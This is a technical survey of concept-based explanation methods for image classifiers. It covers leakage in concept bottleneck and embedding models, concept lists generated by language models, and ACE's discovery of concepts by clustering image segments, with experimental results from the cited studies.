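Even a score based on a small patch may depend on the wrong patch. CUB marks the position of 15 body parts, so Saralajew and colleagues could check whether the patch with the highest score for "yellow wing" was near a wing. They counted a patch as a hit if it lay within about 34 pixels of the right part in images 224 pixels wide, and compared networks trained on the two sets of labels.

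| Body part | Hits, voted labels | Hits, per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With voted labels, the network often predicted wing and belly attributes from the head. This makes sense because the head is a good clue to the species, and the species determines every voted label. Training on per-image labels reduced this reliance on the head, though tails and legs remained difficult, perhaps because they are small.

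The researchers also blurred the relevant body part to see whether the concept's score fell. In the patch-based network trained on voted labels, where scores run from −1 to 1, this lowered them by 0.44 on average. That was 0.36 more than blurring a random area, but only 0.15 more than blurring an unrelated body part. The drop from blurring the relevant part was 0.76 for head attributes but only 0.14 for attributes of other body parts.

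Earlier tests had produced similar results. Margeloiu and colleagues published saliency maps showing that a CBM's scores for wing pattern or leg colour depended on the whole bird. According to Saralajew and colleagues, Qihan Huang's group later found that most concepts in standard CBMs failed a similar test of position with each of eight networks. Raman and colleagues found that, in two newer designs, masking parts of the bird changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, whether or not the masked area was relevant.

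Correcting a concept score by hand can mislead the model if its final step has learned to use that score as evidence about more than the named concept. For example, the final step may treat the "curved beak" score as evidence about the whole bird. If a person then changes the score based on the beak alone, the new score doesn't mean what the final step learned to treat it as meaning. The audit didn't test corrections, so it gives a reason to expect this problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

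### Concept embedding models

Some designs let extra information through deliberately. A *concept embedding model* (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, compute two vectors from the image for every concept, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent". The concept's predicted probability p then mixes them:

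ĉ = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

Suppose a photograph of a raven gives c⁺ = (2, 0.8) and c⁻ = (−2, 0.8) for "black wings", and the model wrongly predicts p = 0.1. The mixture is then (−1.6, 0.8). Correcting p to 1 changes the mixture to (2, 0.8). The first number now indicates black wings, but the second is unchanged and could still distinguish ravens from crows, whose photographs might give 0.3. In a standard CBM, the correction would replace the concept's only number and erase any information it carried about the species.

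During training, a concept embedding model (CEM) has its predicted probability for a concept replaced with the true value a quarter of the time, so the final step, which predicts the class, learns to respond to corrections. With a random quarter of the attributes in the CUB bird dataset, a CEM reached 74.4 percent accuracy, 18 percentage points more than a jointly trained concept bottleneck model.

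In their 2022 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a concept embedding model (CEM) on 28 bird attributes, then used a simple linear model to predict the other 84 from its vectors with 94.3 percent accuracy. They took this as a sign that the vectors are interpretable, but it could equally be a sign of leakage, where the vectors carry information beyond the concepts they were trained to represent. However, bird attributes are related, so the 28 true labels alone would also predict many of the others.

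The audit shows how much of the information a CEM uses is missing from its concept scores. A CEM trained on the voted labels identified 76.9 percent of the birds, but a probe given only the scores that a user would see identified 69.7 percent. A probe on the internal vectors reached 75.0 percent. With per-image labels, the CEM's accuracy was 67.5 percent and the score probe's was 52.2 percent. For a joint CBM, the gap between the model and the score probe was 3.6 points with voted labels and 1.0 point with per-image labels. These gaps probably reflect differences in how the probe and the model's final step were trained, because that step receives only the scores.

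The CEM's scores also barely responded to blurring. On a scale from 0 to 1, hiding the relevant body part lowered them by 0.034, only 0.017 more than hiding a random area, yet the predicted species changed in 19.4 percent of cases. The scores fell so little partly because the voted labels are the same whether or not a part is visible, so the model learned to keep a score high even when the wings are hidden.

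### Side channels

A *side channel*, or *residual*, is a set of extra units that have no concept labels and feed directly into the final step. The answer becomes f(g(x), r(x)), where r(x) is the output of those units. Researchers often call a model with a side channel a hybrid CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured 72.1 percent accuracy for a hybrid model using a quarter of CUB's attributes, about the same as for an ordinary network.

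The extra units can also represent the listed concepts, and f can then ignore the labelled units. The 2022 comparison found that correcting concepts in hybrid models had little effect on their accuracy. Setting concepts to wrong values also had little effect, which suggests that the models mostly relied on the side channel.

Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, propose three tests of what a hybrid model uses:

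1. Replace all predicted concepts with their true values.
2. Replace them with the concept values of a randomly chosen image.
3. Replace the side channel's output with that of a randomly chosen image.

If the concept list is complete and the model relies on it, replacing the concepts with random values should reduce accuracy almost to guessing, while randomizing the side channel should make no difference. The results are harder to interpret when the list is incomplete. CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, has 100 classes in 20 groups of five. Using the groups as concepts allows 20 percent accuracy, compared with 1 percent for guessing, and the rest has to come from the side channel. The side channel might identify the class outright, making the concepts redundant, or it might only indicate the class's position within its group, which does not identify the class without the right group.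 Both models could be equally accurate, but only the second would fail when given random concepts.

Zabounidis and colleagues also describe ways to keep the two parts separate, such as penalizing correlations between them or their estimated mutual information.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work on CEMs, argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. By definition, a model that uses only the true concepts from an incomplete list can't use all the information in the input. The more contentious claim is that a model can use the missing information without losing what makes concept models useful.

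He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must consist of a part that corrections change and a remainder, R. *Sufficiency* requires the remainder to contain everything about the answer that the concepts leave out:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

*Localization* requires that the part that corrections change be as informative about the answer as the true concept, given everything else. In the raven example, the 2 would have to carry the information about black wings, and the 0.8 would have to carry only what the list omits.

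To encourage this, he adds a loss, L_int, to the usual task and concept losses. It measures the error in the answer after true values replace all the predicted concepts, with the leaked information left in place. He proves that minimizing it maximizes sufficiency, assuming that corrections change only the concept part and that the final step is flexible enough. He has no proof for localization, but suggests that networks learn it because reading a concept from the place where corrections appear is simpler than storing it twice.

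The main test used 22 CUB attributes and a hybrid model with 500 extra units. With L_int, the model reached 73.3 percent accuracy, compared with 47.6 percent for an independent CBM, and its concept predictions were almost as good (an AUROC of 0.937 against 0.939). Corrections improved the hybrid model's answers only when it used L_int. Adding L_int had the same effect on CEMs trained without random corrections. These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless.

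He also compared the five largest final-step weights for each species in the hybrid model and the independent CBM. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two independent CBMs with different random starts (4.5). Without L_int, only 2.0 were the same. This shows that the hybrid model ranks the named concepts in a similar way, but not that it relies mainly on them, because many small weights can add up to more than a few large ones. For example, 500 weights of 0.1 add up to 50, while five weights of 2 add up to 10. The extra units must matter a great deal, since the model is 26 points more accurate than the CBM without them.

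### Can the user still follow the reasoning?

Critics of leakage argue that it prevents a user who sees only the concept scores from reconstructing how the model reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this is true of any model with an incomplete concept list, leaky or not, and that a partial explanation is still useful.

The reply treats why a bird is a raven and why the model answered "raven" as the same question. An incomplete list can't fully explain the first, whatever model uses it. But in a CBM without a side channel, the scores do explain the second, even if the answer is wrong, because they determine the answer and a user can recalculate it. With a CEM, the audit's probes could not reproduce a substantial share of the accuracy in this way, so here the experiments support the critics. No experiment can decide whether a transparent model that is right 48 percent of the time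 is preferable to a partly opaque one that is right 73 percent of the time, because that depends on the use.

### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Leaked information can also interfere with corrections when images differ from the training data. In 2025, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues turned scattered pixels in test images black or white. Even after they corrected every concept, a CEM remained much less accurate on the noisy images than on clean ones. A standard CBM was equally accurate on both after the same corrections, because its corrected values are the same constants for every image.

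They call this *leakage poisoning*. In the raven example, noise might change the 0.8 to 5, a value the final step was never trained on. Correcting "black wings" leaves the 5 in place.

MixCEM builds each concept vector from a fixed part, the same for all images, and an image-dependent part. It multiplies the image-dependent part by 1 − H(p), where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is the uncertainty of that prediction in bits. At p = 0.99, the uncertainty is 0.08, so the image-dependent part is scaled to 92 percent of its original size. At p = 0.6, it is scaled to only 3 percent. This works because predictions tend to be less certain on noisy images, but it would not help with an unfamiliar image on which the model is confidently wrong.

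With a quarter of the attributes, MixCEM matched CEM's accuracy on clean bird images (74.5 against 74.4 percent). With noise in 5 percent of the pixels and no corrections, accuracy fell to 29.7 percent for MixCEM and 24.1 percent for CEM. Corrections on noisy images helped MixCEM much more than CEM, though they didn't always bring its accuracy back to the level on clean images. The experiments show that leakage can undermine corrections on shifted data, and that a different design can reduce the damage without giving up the extra information.

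### Correcting only some of the concepts

L_int concerns the case in which someone has corrected every concept, but people usually correct only a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, examines what happens when only some of the concepts have been corrected.

A correction can provably do unlimited harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. Suppose the correct answer is C + 10U, where C is a listed concept, U is an unlisted one, and both are 0 or 1. The side channel stores whether U differs from the *predicted* value of C, and the final step works out U from that stored value and the prediction.

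Suppose C = 1 and U = 0, so the correct answer is 1, but the model wrongly predicts C = 0. The side channel stores "same" because U matches the predicted C. The final step therefore decodes U as 0 and outputs 0, an error of 1. If someone then corrects C to 1, the side channel still stores "same", so the final step decodes U as 1 and outputs 11, an error of 10.

The proof shows that the two conditions do not guarantee that corrections are safe. Espinosa Zarlenga had written that the behaviour of the final step also matters, so he had not quite claimed such a guarantee. The example also does not count against L_int, which would heavily penalize this model for its error after the correction.

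Verghese and colleagues tested L_int by drawing up 80 lists of 50 CUB attributes and training three hybrid models on each list. They corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders and recorded the average loss on the test images. Without L_int, correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss by 0.0198. With L_int, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2 percent of the orders the loss was above its starting value at some point. Lists that left out more information were associated with more harm.

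The harm is smaller than the 91.2 percent figure suggests, because that figure counts any increase above 0.00000001. The largest increase averaged 0.0054, enough to lower a 60.0 percent probability for the correct species to about 59.7 percent. These are averages over many photographs, so a correction could do more harm on a single one.

To reduce the harm that remained with L_int alone, the researchers added a loss called L_mono. Training now corrects a random set of concepts and then one more, and L_mono penalizes the model if the extra correction makes its answer worse. The largest increase fell to 0.0004 and the share of orders with any harm fell to 51.4 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 78 percent.

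If correcting all 50 concepts lowers the loss by only 0.0019, the corrections do almost no harm but also help very little. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model gained far more from corrections. One likely reason is that he used the voted labels, which give the model information about the species with every correction, while Verghese and colleagues used the per-image labels. The models also differed in other ways, so only testing the same model with both sets of labels could show how much of the benefit comes from the concepts themselves.

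## Concept lists written by language models

CUB has about 3.7 million attribute labels, but few other image collections have anything comparable. Since 2022, researchers have built bottleneck models in which a language model writes the concept list and an image-text model scores the images against it, so nobody has to label the images.

### Building a label-free model

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn an already trained network into a bottleneck model as follows:

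1. Ask the language model GPT-3 for each class's most important features, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. Filter the resulting phrases.
3. Use CLIP to score how well each phrase fits each training image.
4. Fit a matrix W_c that turns the network's features into one score per phrase, so that each score rises and falls with CLIP's score for that phrase across the training images.
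5. Fit a linear layer W_f that predicts the class from the concept scores, with a penalty that leaves only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

Step 4 compares the two sets of scores with a variant of the CLIP-Dissect measure. The variant standardizes both sets, cubes every value and takes the cosine similarity. Cubing gives the strongest responses the most weight, since a value three standard deviations above average becomes 27, while a value one standard deviation above stays at 1.

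The filters in step 2 delete phrases that are longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name or another phrase, or given low CLIP scores even on the best-matching images. After step 4, a last filter drops concepts whose learned scores don't follow CLIP's closely enough. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the filters cut the list from 177 phrases to 142. They removed "a cat" because it names a class and so would explain nothing, and "the ocean" because the list already had "the sea". They also removed "legs" and "long legs", although the photographs include horses and deer, probably because CLIP gives low scores to such small images. The CLIP filter tests whether CLIP recognizes a concept, so it can remove concepts that the images do show.

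The ImageNet model used 4,505 concepts and was 72.0 percent accurate, compared with 76.1 percent for the original network. On CUB, a model with 211 concepts was 74.3 percent accurate, compared with 76.7 percent for the original. Because the last layer is linear, people can edit it. When the model misclassified a laundry hamper as a shopping basket, Oikarinen and colleagues raised the weight of "made of rope or string" for hampers and lowered it for baskets. Five such edits corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong.

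*Post-hoc* bottlenecks also start from a trained network, but they don't need to learn a concept layer from CLIP's scores. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes two sources for the concept directions: CAVs fitted to example pictures and CLIP's vectors for written phrases. If the concept list is incomplete, a side channel can pass the network's features directly to the answer.

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced LaBo, which uses CLIP's scores as the concept values. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and a smaller language model cuts them into phrases. An algorithm then selects phrases that fit few classes and together cover the range of what GPT-3 wrote. Before training, each class's weights are set to favour the phrases GPT-3 wrote about it. With one labelled image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4 percent over 11 datasets, compared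 with 51.7 percent for a linear probe on the same CLIP features. With all the training images, the probe was slightly ahead, with 87.4 percent to LaBo's 85.7. The phrases evidently supply useful knowledge when images are scarce, but it is less clear what they contribute when there are plenty.

### Why the names may not matter

Let **z** be the vector of *d* features that the network computes for an image. The concept scores are W_c **z**, with one row of W_c per phrase, and the class scores are W_f W_c **z**. Now suppose someone trains a linear classifier V directly on the features, without any concepts. If W_c has at least *d* linearly independent rows, there is a matrix W_c⁺ that undoes it, so that W_c⁺ W_c **z** = **z**. Setting W_f = V W_c⁺ then gives

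W_f W_c **z** = V W_c⁺ W_c **z** = V **z**

The bottleneck model produces exactly the same class scores as V, whatever the concepts are called.

For example, suppose there are two features, z₁ and z₂, and V gives a class the score 3z₁ + z₂. If the score for "striped" is z₁ + z₂ and the score for "furry" is z₁ − z₂, the class score equals 2 × striped + 1 × furry. Another list might contain "emperor", with a score of z₁, and "magistrate", with a score of z₁ + 2z₂. The class score then equals 2.5 × emperor + 0.5 × magistrate. The two explanations use different concepts, but the predictions are identical for every image.

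Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the *linearity problem* and argue that it makes a model's behaviour independent of its concept list. This claim is too strong for the label-free model that Oikarinen and colleagues built, because its last layer has at most a few dozen nonzero weights per class, while V W_c⁺ would usually need far more, and the CUB model has only 211 concepts for 512 features. The argument does show that high accuracy is not evidence that the concept names are right, but they may still be. The score for "striped", for example, may follow stripes closely.

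Shorter lists offer only partial protection. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, consider a W_c filled with random numbers, which represents *k* meaningless concepts. They prove that the best final layer can approximate any class score **w** · **z** + b with an expected squared error of at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖**w**‖²

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 512 features, 256 random concepts halve this limit and 512 reduce it to zero.

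### Random words as concepts

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) made each "concept" from one to five random English words, used CLIP to score the photographs in CUB against these concepts, and trained a linear classifier on the scores. With 512 concepts, random words did as well as attributes written by GPT-3. With 256, they were still competitive, but with 64 their accuracy fell sharply.

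Yan and colleagues also tried phrases made of random colours and the word "wings". These phrases did worse than random words when the lists were long but better when they were short. This is probably because CLIP's vectors for unrelated words are nearly perpendicular, so a long list of them preserves almost everything in the image vector. The vectors for wing-colour phrases point in similar directions and preserve less, but the information they preserve is relevant to birds.

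Meaningful words therefore matter more in short lists. To find a good short list, Yan and colleagues trained a small set of vectors to separate bird species, then replaced each vector with the closest phrase written by GPT-3. With 32 phrases, the classifier identified 60.3 percent of the birds.

Yan and colleagues also compared human labels with CLIP scores for CUB's 312 attributes. Classification accuracy was 47.4 percent when people had labelled the attributes as present or absent, and 52.6 percent when CLIP scored them. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the human labels, but it also suggests that a CLIP score contains information beyond the attribute it is named for. The score for "black wings" can vary with the rest of the bird, as the predicted values in other soft bottlenecks do.

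Even among sensible lists, the choice can affect a model's explanations more than its accuracy. When Oikarinen and colleagues had GPT-3 write the ImageNet list again, accuracy changed by only 0.06 percentage points, but the concepts behind individual decisions could be quite different.

### Limiting the concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models by their *number of effective concepts* (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class in the last layer. A model with 4,505 concepts has an NEC of five if each class uses five of them on average. With a low NEC, the last layer is less able to reconstruct an arbitrary classifier, and a person can inspect every concept that contributed to a decision.

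Showing only the five largest weights of an ordinary model doesn't have the same effect. Deleting all the other weights from models trained on CUB changed 49 percent of the label-free model's predictions and 81 percent of LaBo's. A display of the top five concepts would have left out much of what determined those predictions.

Their own model, VLG-CBM, also changes how the concepts get their labels. It starts from the same kind of GPT-3 list, but an object detector that accepts written descriptions searches the training images for each phrase. The concept layer learns from the detections, and phrases the detector never finds are removed. The table shows accuracy at an NEC of five. The "Random" row uses an untrained concept layer, and the last row uses features from a network already trained to identify the bird species.

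| Dataset and features | Random | Label-free | LaBo | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 78.7% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 24.3% | 59.7% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 42.0% | 60.4% |
| CUB, bird-trained network | 68.9% | 53.5% | not applicable | 75.8% |

With CLIP features, the limit separates meaningful concepts from random ones fairly well. With the bird-trained network, the random layer beats the label-free model by 15 points and comes within 7 points of VLG-CBM. The species are already easy to separate in that network's features, so about five random directions per species are enough to tell most of them apart. Leakage can therefore occur even when NEC is low, and a comparison with random concepts is still necessary.

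VLG-CBM's concept labels may also contain information about the class. For each training image, the detector looks only for the phrases that GPT-3 wrote about that image's class. If "black wings" is on the raven's list but not the crow's, every crow is labeled as lacking black wings. A model could then predict the concept label partly by recognizing the species, as with CUB's majority vote.

### A relevance measure and a nonlinear layer

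Tapli and colleagues obtained more than 85 percent accuracy on ImageNet100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, both with a list of random letter strings and, separately, with a list of terms from a Wikipedia article on Roman law. They propose two remedies.

One is a test of the list before training. An image-text model scores every phrase for an image. The test standardizes the scores, keeps the 100 highest and converts them into proportions that add up to 1. It then calculates the *entropy* of these proportions, which is low when a few phrases stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 score equally. With the image-text model SAIL, the GPT-3 list for ImageNet100 had an average entropy of 3.66, equivalent to an even spread over about 39 phrases. The Roman law list had 4.50, equivalent to about 90.

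Tapli and colleagues' figures for CLIP don't support the clear separation they report across image-text models. On ImageNet100, where lower is better, the relevant list scored 4.479 and the Roman law list 4.480. On CUB, the Roman law list (4.422) even scored better than the human-chosen bird attributes (4.456). The measure might be useful with SAIL, but it would not help much with CLIP, which most label-free models use.

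The other remedy is to put a ReLU inside the concept layer, so that W_f and W_c no longer combine into a single matrix. With this change, replacing the GPT-3 list with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 percentage points. The model with random strings was still right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for guessing.

The linearity argument may explain this. The nonlinear layer learns to predict the image-text model's scores, which are weighted sums of that model's image features. If the predictions were perfect and the list were long enough, the last layer could reproduce any linear classifier on those features, again regardless of which phrases the list contained.

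The ReLU also reduced accuracy with the relevant list, from 88.0 to 82.3 percent. Tapli and colleagues recovered about three points by training the last layer to imitate a linear probe that reached 91.3 percent accuracy on the original features. Since that probe doesn't use concepts, imitating it might lead the last layer to use leaked information. They acknowledge that these models still need testing for leakage.

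### Shuffled concepts

In November 2026, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* applied its shuffling test to the label-free model. The model was 65.3 percent accurate when the CLIP scores were shuffled among the CIFAR-100 training images, and 64.8 percent accurate with the correct scores. The accuracy of a bottleneck model with hard concept values fell to 1 percent, the level of chance.

The difference probably comes from how the two models handle concepts they cannot predict. A hard model trained on shuffled labels can learn only how common each concept is, so it gives nearly every image the same values. The label-free model's training depends on the pattern of the concept scores but not their size, and the model then standardizes them. Even meaningless scores therefore still vary between images, and the last layer can use them as it would use random directions.

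The filter that drops poorly matched concepts had to be switched off for the test, because it would have removed all the concepts being tested. A label-free model built in the normal way would therefore not contain such meaningless units. The result shows that the model's accuracy doesn't depend on what its units represent, but it doesn't show that the names a normal model gives its units are wrong.

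Correcting concept values provides separate evidence of leakage in models trained on the correct scores. On CIFAR-10, setting 50 randomly chosen concepts to their "true" values lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 86.7 to 77.8 percent but raised a hard model's from 86.8 to 89.3 percent. The true values were yes-or-no labels from CLIP, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would respond to corrections based on human judgements.

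### Cost, coverage and the limits of words

A generated list makes it practical to build bottleneck models for collections that nobody would label by hand. Oikarinen and colleagues trained theirs on a single graphics processor in a few minutes to 20 hours. GPT-3 also covers specialized subjects that older sources miss. ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, had nothing useful on birds such as the groove-billed ani, and accuracy on CUB fell to 2.2 percent when the researchers took their concepts from it. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) still uses two of the three original prompts, now with GPT-4, and several of the same filters.

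Every concept on the list must be something people can put into words, however long the list is. The ImageNet model confused barn spiders with European garden spiders because it had no concept that separated them. Oikarinen and colleagues note that telling two species of snake apart may depend on fine patterns that are hard to describe. Asking GPT-3 for more phrases would not help if the difference cannot easily be described.

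The image-text model must also be able to recognize the concept. GPT-3 listed "loud music" as a concept for one label-free model, and LaBo's list for a goldfinch included visits to bird tables, which few photographs show. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) attributes such problems to writing the list without reference to the training images or the image encoder, and starts instead from features discovered in CLIP. Filters can remove phrases that CLIP doesn't recognize, but CLIP will still miss any important signs those phrases describe. For medical images, Oikarinen and colleagues therefore still recommend bottleneck models trained on human labels where such labels exist.

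## ACE: finding concepts by clustering image segments

Even if a language model writes thousands of phrases, an analyst can test only for concepts that a person or a model has already named. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) argue that methods limited to concepts people have already labelled can discover very little, because the number of possible concepts is unlimited and people may not think of the ones that matter.

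ACE (automated concept-based explanation) starts from segments of photographs instead of a predefined list of concepts. It groups the segments that produce similar activations in a network, then uses TCAV to score how important each group is for a class. People can name the groups afterwards, but the method works without names.

### From photographs to scored clusters

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3 and 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, the method works as follows:

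1. Take 50 training images of the class.
2. Cut each image into 15 segments, then again into 50 and into 80. The software, SLIC, groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The different sizes are meant to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
3. Fill the area around each segment with grey, resize the result to the network's input size, and record the activations in a late layer.
4. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with K-means, which assigns each segment to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats.
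5. Keep only the 40 segments nearest to each centre.
6. Drop rare and small clusters.
7. Calculate a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the concept examples.

Step 6 keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the images, if they come from more than a quarter of the images and number more than 50, or if they number more than 100. The thresholds of 50 and 100 presumably apply to cluster sizes before step 5, since no cluster has more than 40 segments afterwards.

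Step 5 discards at least 86 percent of the segments. Fifty images with 145 segments each give 7,250 segments, an average of 290 for each of the 25 clusters. ACE keeps at most 40 per cluster, or 1,000 in total.

### How people judged the clusters

Ghorbani and colleagues wanted each example of a concept to be meaningful on its own, the examples to look alike, and the concept to be necessary for predicting the class correctly. The review by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, described these goals as somewhat vague.

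About 30 people tried to find the odd one out among six images, as a test of whether a concept's examples look alike. They were right 99 percent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 percent for Broden's, compared with 17 percent for guessing. With 15 questions of each kind, the difference between ACE and Broden is 0.3 questions per person.

In a second test, 30 people chose the more meaningful of two sets, one with four segments from a concept and one with four random segments from the same class. They picked the concept 95.6 percent of the time, then described it in one word. On average, 56 percent used the most common word or a synonym, and 77 percent used one of the two most common words. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", so some of the disagreement was about how specific to be.

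Step 5 keeps only the most typical segments of each cluster, so good results on the first test are likely. Finding the odd one out also requires only that the other images resemble each other more than they resemble the intruder.

A later study, *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023), was less favourable to ACE. It applied ACE to a smaller network and photographs of cars, birds and other animals. Participants accepted 53 percent of ACE's patches as good explanations, and judged two patches from the same concept to be similar only 31 percent of the time. The questions were stricter, since a good patch had to show identifying parts of the subject and nothing else, so a clear patch of sky would fail. The best of the seven methods tested scored only 43 percent for similarity.

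Clusters that look coherent may also do little to help people understand a network. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, tested whether explanations helped people predict a classifier's answers on new images. They divided participants' accuracy by that of people who saw no explanations, so a score of 1 means no benefit. ACE scored 1.15 on the task of telling huskies from wolves, compared with 1.34 for a common type of heatmap. It scored 1.05 on identifying leaves and 0.78 on telling apart two species of fox, though none of the methods helped with the foxes.

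### Jerseys, red squares and stitched images

ACE is most useful when it finds concepts an analyst might not have thought to look for. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. Someone using TCAV would probably have collected pictures of balls and might never have tested jerseys.

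In *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) tested whether ACE could find a concept they had planted. They put a small red square in the corner of every image of cancerous tissue and trained a network on the images. ACE found a cluster of red squares with a high TCAV score, which no list of medical concepts would have included. But ACE shows segments without their surroundings, so it could not reveal that a network relies only on the centre of an image.

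To check the importance scores, Ghorbani and colleagues cut 1,000 other images into segments and matched each segment to the nearest concept. Keeping only the top five concepts brought accuracy "within 80%" of the original, which presumably means about 80 percent of it. Removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80 percent of the images it had classified correctly.

Some of this damage may come from the removal itself. A convolutional network takes a complete image as input, so removing a segment means painting over it. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out random patches of images and found that a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". When a quarter of the image was covered, its predictions were largely unrelated to the picture.

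The area of a concept also affects the removal test, since covering half an image lowers accuracy more than covering a corner. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, therefore repeated the test with more realistic filling and compared methods by the share of pixels removed. Accuracy fell more slowly when they removed ACE's concepts than when they removed those found by MCD. The comparison put ACE at a disadvantage, because ACE ranks concepts only for a whole class, while MCD ranked them separately for each image.

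Ghorbani and colleagues also made 100 images per class by placing segments from the class's four most important concepts at random on a blank image. The network classified more than 80 percent of these images correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, including zebra, and more than 40 percent for over half of the classes. Guessing among 1,000 classes would get 0.1 percent right. So for many classes, the network needs little of the object's usual layout. The test doesn't show that it needs all four concepts, because one distinctive patch of zebra skin might be enough.

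### Where human judgement returns

Nobody chooses ACE's concepts in advance, but human judgement still affects what it can find. SLIC divides images along visible changes in colour and brightness, without using the network, so the segments need not correspond to anything the network treats as a unit, as Vielhaben and colleagues point out. For example, a relationship between two distant parts of an image can't appear as a single segment. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that more abstract concepts would be hard to extract.

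The clustering step uses the network's measure of similarity in place of a person's judgment. Ghorbani and colleagues measured similarity in the late layers of an ImageNet network because earlier research had found that distances there match human perception well. Among those layers, they chose the one that best balanced similarity of texture against similarity of objects. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) reports that ACE mostly grouped unrelated segments together when used with networks not trained on ImageNet. Those networks may have represented the images poorly or grouped them in ways that people don't recognize.

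The filters narrow the results further. Suppose 5 of the 50 images have a photographer's watermark, and each contributes three segments to a cluster. The cluster has 15 segments from a tenth of the images, so ACE drops it, even if the network relies entirely on the watermark in those images. If a pattern appears in many different surroundings, its segments may have widely scattered activations, and step 5 will keep only the most typical version.

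Some of the surviving clusters still looked incoherent. Ghorbani and colleagues grant that the network may represent segments as similar when people would not see them as similar. They add that no incoherent concept was among the five most important for any of the 100 classes. This suggests that the network relies little on such concepts, but they could also have ranked lower because a mixed cluster may have no single direction for TCAV to test, even if the network uses everything in it.

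In one case, ACE found three clusters of ocean surface (wavy, calm and shiny), all with similarly high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues list this as a possible drawback because the clusters would look like duplicates to people. They leave open whether the network represents the three surfaces differently. If it does, merging them into "ocean" would hide that distinction, as would a predefined list with only the word "sea". But K-means always produces the number of clusters it is told to, so it could have divided a continuous range of water into three arbitrary parts. Rerunning it with other numbers of clusters would show whether the same three groups keep appearing.

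Sauter and colleagues had to choose the number of clusters by trial and error, reducing it when they saw duplicates and raising it when concepts looked mixed. This makes the results easier to interpret, but people's idea of a single concept then helps determine what the method finds. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*, go further and have users define concepts by labelling segments, because automatic clusters may not match human concepts.

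ACE can also produce too many concepts to browse easily, because it treats each class separately. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptExplainer*, extracted 1,211 concepts from 143 ImageNet classes and had to cluster these concepts before people could navigate them. Stripes, for instance, appeared as a concept for both zebras and lionfish. Many of the concepts for "tiger cat" looked random, which may partly reflect labelling errors, since some images with that label showed tigers.

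### Grey padding and lost scale

A segment surrounded by grey looks unlike any photograph the network saw in training. Sauter and colleagues found that their networks treated the outline of the segment as a sign of cancer, which made the extracted concepts seem random. The problem disappeared when they trained the networks on images with random grey patches. Someone explaining an already trained network can't use this fix.

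The padding can also distort the TCAV scores. In *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) point out that ACE compares padded, resized segments with whole random photographs. The resulting direction may therefore partly represent padding and enlargement rather than the concept. Resizing also makes a small hole look like a large one, and in a factory the size may determine whether the hole is a defect.

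One test of ACE used a network that detected cracks in concrete with 99.9 percent accuracy. Cracks were the only significant feature in the images, so concepts containing them should have had high scores. But only about 20 percent of ACE's concepts contained cracks, and most of those scored close to zero. No concept scored above 0.61. Part of the problem is that SLIC cuts along edges, so it can separate a crack from the concrete around it.

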